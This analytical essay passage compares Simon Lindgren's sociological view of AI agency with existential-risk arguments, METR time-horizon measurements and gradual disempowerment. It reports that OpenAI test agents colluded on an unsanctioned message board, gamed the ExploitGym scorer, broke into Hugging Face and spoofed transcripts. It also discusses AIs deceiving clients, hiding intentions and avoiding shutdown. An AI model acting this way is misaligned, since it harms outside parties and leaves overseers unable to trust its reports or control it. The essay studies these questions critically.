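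Lee studies how scientists deal in practice with the question of who or what has agency, without trying to settle it. Lee calls their work of arranging and valuing human and machine judgement "agencing". Some biologists want to know each specimen closely and fear that algorithms will spoil their data. Laboratories that process huge numbers of samples rely on algorithms to remove noise, and those that use machine learning care most about how well a model predicts. Lee also notes that a laboratory that imports a trained model imports choices that people made elsewhere. This supports Lindgren's case, because a machine that seems to decide alone may be applying judgements that someone made years earlier.

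Dahlin found that people could change their minds about autonomy within a single conversation. Before the visit, Dahlin had suggested in an email that the CyberKnife's tasks might be autonomous "to some extent". John objected that the machine "does not do anything on its own", but soon afterwards he described how it considered the available beams and found the best solution. Anna, a radiotherapist, said that it sometimes "wanders off and acts on its own". Dahlin calls autonomy a "double-edged sword". Staff relied on the machine's independence when it helped them work, but denied it when thinking about safety.

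Separating the meanings of autonomy removes some of this inconsistency, because John can say without contradiction that the software calculates by itself and that people decide what the treatment is for. Some remains, because he also insisted that the machine makes no decisions about how the treatment is delivered, although its software works out every beam. The way he assigned responsibility may explain the rest. John said that he had made the treatment plan himself. When asked about errors, he said that the robot never makes mistakes and blamed a past incident in France on the people who had programmed it.

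Campedelli starts from ANT and shares Lindgren's minimal definition of social agency, but still regards AI agents as increasingly autonomous. This autonomy is mainly operational, meaning that AI agents can make decisions and carry out plans "without continuous, direct human instruction", and so far Lindgren has no reason to disagree.

The difference is that, when many such agents interact, Campedelli expects some to commit crimes because criminals designed them to, as with bots that spread disinformation. Campedelli expects others to break rules even though everyone who built them had lawful aims, and calls this "unplanned emergent deviance". For example, AI assistants that manage investments might learn through their interactions that deceiving clients is profitable. Nobody would have programmed that intention into them, so it would be hard to say who is responsible.

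Campedelli also adopts a definition in which agents pursue "their own objectives (or those delegated by human or artificial principals)". This definition blurs the difference between goal autonomy and delegation. If the investment assistants deceived clients to earn more for the bank that runs them, they would still be serving the bank's aim, so even a crime that no human planned need not involve a machine with its own goals.

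## What the view implies for claims about AI risk

Lindgren seems to have published no direct statement on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people in every relevant respect) or existential risk (the danger that AI could wipe out humanity or permanently end humanity's control over its future). His posts on the social network Bluesky up to June 2025 mention neither. He writes about how people talk about AI and how governments decide to use it. That work has implications for the debate on risk, but others have to work them out.

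### Myth and solutionism

Rudolph reports that Lindgren calls AI an "empty signifier" in his introduction to the handbook. Political theorists use this term for a word that very different groups can rally behind because it has no settled meaning. A credit-scoring program, a chatbot and an imagined superintelligence all count as "AI", so a success with one can raise people's expectations of the others. Lindgren also describes AI as a mythology that people repeat in marketing, at conferences and in "overblown media reporting". In the 2023 book he writes that "AI is driven by myths that animate it as magic".

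This explains how belief in AI spreads but, as with "ideology", it can't tell us which beliefs are false.

Lindgren and Dignum's handbook chapter is titled "Beyond AI solutionism". Solutionism is the belief that the right technology can solve almost any social problem. In Umeå University's *Beyond AI Solutionism*, an abstract for a talk of the same name, the speaker complains that many people think AI will inevitably be widely adopted and can solve anything if someone takes care of the side effects. The speaker says that "AI is not magic" and that people wrongly expect it to cure unfair credit checks, racism and sexism. For example, a bank could buy a more accurate scoring model and still turn away people with irregular incomes, because its lending rules exclude them.

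### The Swedish AI Commission

In December 2023 the Swedish government appointed a commission to propose ways of strengthening the development and use of AI. The commission's *Roadmap for Sweden*, published the following year, made 75 proposals. The trade association TechSverige urged the government to adopt them as its strategy. TechSverige's *AI Commission raises the bar for government* (2024) quoted the commission's warning that a passive approach was "the worst and most risky option".

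In *The Swedish AI Commission's Strategic Roadmap Dodges Question Zero*, Lindgren, Tucker and Dignum (2024) objected that the commission had skipped Question Zero, which the programme for Umeå University's *AI Policy Lab Day 2025* defines as whether AI is the right solution to a given problem. DIGSUM announced the piece under another title, "AI is not the answer, until we know the question", and warned that the roadmap risked forgetting research in the social sciences and humanities.

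The government deserves part of this criticism, because it had asked how to strengthen the use of AI, not whether to. Question Zero can also be easy to answer. The commission used AI and other translation software, with "fairly minimal human post-editing", to translate its own report of nearly 70,000 words into English. This took a few days instead of several weeks. The translator admits that the result may not be fully consistent, but inconsistencies in the translation would do little harm. A welfare authority that wants to score applicants would need a much longer discussion. In July 2026, researchers at HHAI (2026), a conference on hybrid human-artificial intelligence, invited policymakers to a workshop on criteria for assessing AI systems before they are deployed.

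### Fears of a takeover

Some of Lindgren's colleagues have been more direct about superintelligence. In *Why We Shouldn't Pause Research on AI*, Dignum, Balkenius and colleagues (2023) wanted to address the actual impact of AI "rather than causing alarm about theoretical risks". The Lindgren among the co-authors is Helena, not Simon.

In *The Danger of Smart Ideologies*, from Lindgren's handbook, the management professor Peter Bloom (2023) goes further and calls fears of an AI takeover "overblown and misguided". He sees a greater danger in AI that presents the dominant ideas of capitalism as objective fact. In his view, people who fear a takeover assume that machines would want to be our masters because humans have historically behaved that way. He adds that if there is a threat, humans created it, and only a profound change in social values can remove it.

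Lindgren edited the book, but he may not agree with every chapter. Bloom's point about motives also doesn't address Bostrom's argument, in which a machine gathers resources and avoids shutdown to achieve some other goal, without any wish to rule. Technical remedies can also reduce human-made threats, as when engineers made cars safer with better brakes without first changing how society felt about speed.

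### Questions for people who warn about AI

Lindgren hasn't drawn out what his view implies for warnings of this kind, but someone who accepted it and heard that a system was dangerous would ask who built it, who put it to use and who profits from it. The answers can affect how dangerous the system is. A model that is good at hacking poses less risk in an isolated laboratory than at a company that has given it customers' passwords to cut staffing costs.

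The same person would treat talk of unstoppable AI as a political claim. Dignum did so in a July 2026 interview with the Carnegie Council, arguing that technology reflects deliberate human decisions about what to build and who benefits. *The overlooked divide in the AI debate*, a July 2026 essay by the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, discusses a statement by the AI company Anthropic that is a good test case. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or pausing the most advanced AI development. However, the company would not pause alone, because competitors with weaker safety standards would catch up. This may well describe the market accurately, but governments could bind all the competitors at once, so the race continues partly because governments have decided not to.

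People who fear superintelligence can agree. Häggström, for example, wants governments to halt the race to build it, which amounts to asking Question Zero about superintelligence and answering no.

An analysis of who profits from claims about AI risk also has to identify correctly who believes them. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, write that the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, through their ties to Vice President JD Vance, helped move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, counts Andreessen among the "accelerationists", who fear that excessive concern about safety will slow AI down. Häggström is right, since Andreessen's 2023 essay on the subject is called "Why AI will save the world". An investor who wants less regulation has little to gain from persuading politicians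 that AI might kill everyone.

One can also infer from this view that organisations should be responsible for what AI systems do, even when the systems don't do what the organisations wanted. Similarly, the owner of a dog that bites a visitor may have to pay compensation, even though the owner neither wanted nor ordered the bite.

### Häggström's argument

Häggström doesn't discuss Lindgren, but his case for existential risk is also a reply to anyone who thinks AI's social origins make it safe. He argues that people can build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and could do so in the not-too-distant future. Unless they make sure its goals match human values, it may develop very different goals and put them ahead of human welfare.

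He supports the claim that such a machine is possible by pointing out that evolution produced human intelligence through crude trial and error. It would be strange if that process had happened to find the best possible brain. He bases the claim about goals on two ideas from the literature. According to the "orthogonality thesis", almost any final goal is compatible with any level of intelligence, so a very clever machine could still care only about making paperclips. The "instrumental convergence thesis" is Bostrom's point about resources and shutdown. It also implies that machines with very different final goals would hide their intentions until they were strong enough to win.

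Häggström's argument is compatible with companies building AI for social and commercial reasons, since he is describing a mistake its makers could make. He also explains that a system without a robot body could be dangerous because it could persuade or deceive people into acting for it. Lindgren and Holmström call AI systems "human-dependent". The machine in Häggström's scenario does depend on humans, but that dependence lets it act through them and does not keep it under control.

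Häggström concedes that the two theses aren't proved like mathematical theorems. One weak point is the assumption that an AI system has a final goal and pursues it consistently. A trained model might instead have a mixture of tendencies that vary by situation, which would make it less predictable but also less able to carry out a long plan. Researchers have to test a given system to find out which description fits it.

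Bareis and colleagues reviewed 81 peer-reviewed articles on existential risk from AI and found that many relied on weaker arguments. Some tie loss of control to machine consciousness, and one predicts that AI will develop motivations once it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Few consider infrastructure, politics or the power of large technology companies. Bareis and colleagues therefore recommend paying more attention to how people embed AI in society, which is close to Lindgren's position. But they searched only two academic databases, in September 2024, and they acknowledge that books, blogs and commentaries dominate this debate. Their criticism of arguments about consciousness also doesn't apply to Häggström's case, which doesn't require AI to be conscious.

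The little evidence that exists goes against the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harms AI already causes. Häggström cites a study by Grunewald, who found that AI ethics gained attention and resources in 2023 after two open letters about extreme risks. In an experiment by Friedrich, people who had first encountered concerns about AI safety were more willing to support work on AI ethics. Häggström calls neither result conclusive.

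In his 2026 essay, he distinguishes critics who think AI is dangerous because it is too stupid from those who think it is becoming too clever. Lindgren doesn't fit either group well, because who controls AI matters whether it is stupid or clever. But a reader who took his remarks about myth and magic to mean that AI can't do much would be siding with the first group, and would have to explain a good deal of recent evidence to the contrary.

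### How much AI systems can do alone

Some of that evidence concerns operational autonomy. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, proposed a measure of something close to it. They timed skilled people on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's "time horizon" is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. A model with a one-hour horizon therefore has an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person an hour, though the model itself may need only minutes.

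The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025. In November 2026 METR reported that public models reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. The tasks are mostly in software and have answers a researcher can check, so the result doesn't mean a model could run a hospital ward for a day. The time horizon is also based on a success rate of one half, which would be far too low for most unsupervised work.

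Each of these tests is an assemblage in Lindgren's sense, because people chose the tasks, wrote the scoring rules and supplied the computers. But METR can give an old model and a new one the same task, and the new one usually gets further, so the models' own abilities explain much of the change.

The figures matter for human control because a supervisor who checks only finished tasks will have to check more and more work at once. They don't show whether models have aims of their own.

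### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI had given them a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Two METR employees and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. UNDEF, Argentina's defence university, summarised their findings in *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*. About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

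Greenblatt (2026) writes in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents found a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then worked together for days to get the scoring software to accept it. OpenAI had at first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to understand how the scoring software worked, as the IT firm noze explains in *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*.

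A researcher who followed Lindgren would start with OpenAI. The company trained the agents, chose the test and decided how to isolate them. Hugging Face had no say in these decisions but suffered the attack. The investigation also depended on OpenAI, which let the investigators in and defined the period in question as 7 to 13 July. California took a similar view of responsibility when it sued the company on 16 November. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. That allegation could be true even if no one at OpenAI wanted the attack to happen.

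This reading explains who could have prevented the break-in, but not why the agents attempted it. Weak safeguards alone don't explain the attempt, since many companies have them and their accounting software doesn't organise attacks on other companies. If the agents had been much less capable, OpenAI would probably have had only a failed test, even with the same safeguards.

Häggström's argument is stronger on this point. He predicts that capable systems will seek information and resources that help them reach a goal, and will deceive people when that is useful. The agents sought information about the scorer and tried to trick it. According to noze, 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, so they couldn't simply trust the agents' records. But the apparent motive concerned a test score, which is very different from seizing control of the world. The argument also doesn't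 cover why OpenAI ran the test as it did, or who should pay for the damage.

It is harder to say whether the agents had goal autonomy. OpenAI presumably trained them to do well on tests, so the goal of a high score came from the company. But OpenAI wanted the score to measure skill, and cheating made it useless for that. Germany's petrol-pricing algorithms made money for their owners when they colluded, whereas the agents worked against the purpose of their own test. This looks like a limited form of goal autonomy that grew out of training.

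The message board fits neither reading very well. Writers on AI risk usually imagine one agent with one goal, but on the board hundreds of agents pooled their work. DeLanda's theory fits this better, because the agents could do things together that they probably could not have done apart. But the agents were machines, and Lindgren's examples of assemblages include many people.

The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to log such incidents and have independent researchers examine the worst. The researchers would ask which "motives" drove the agents and how training and deployment produced those motives, so they would need to study both the model and the company. METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies, which makes it difficult to blame everything on carelessness at OpenAI. These companies train their models in similar ways and compete in the same market,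 and a list of incidents can't show whether the training or the competition matters more.

### Risk without a rebellious agent

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe an existential risk that could arise even if no AI system ever rebelled. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they depend on them. Employers need workers, who are also customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, which gives citizens some bargaining power. If AI does more and more of this work at a lower cost, institutions will have less reason to serve what most people want.

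Changes in one area would also speed up changes in another. A company that had replaced most of its staff could spend the savings on lobbying against a tax on automation. A government that relied on automated policing would have less to fear from a strike or a mass protest. Each decision might make sense to the people who made it, since a company that kept its staff could lose customers to cheaper competitors. Humanity could permanently lose its influence even if every system did exactly what its owner asked.

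This argument is probably the closest of the existential risk arguments to Lindgren's way of thinking, because the danger comes from the connections between companies, governments and machines. It also exposes a gap in the claim that AI depends on humans. AI systems could keep needing technicians and electricity for decades while the institutions that use them came to need most other people less. A critical theorist would add that some people would lose influence faster than others. An insurance company's claims handlers, for example, would lose theirs long before its shareholders did.

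The argument assumes that AI will be able to replace people in most kinds of work, and that voters won't stop this while they still can. Lindgren insists that technology is not an autonomous force, which is a reason to think voters could stop it. They would have to act fairly early, though, because a government that no longer needed their taxes or labour could ignore them more easily.
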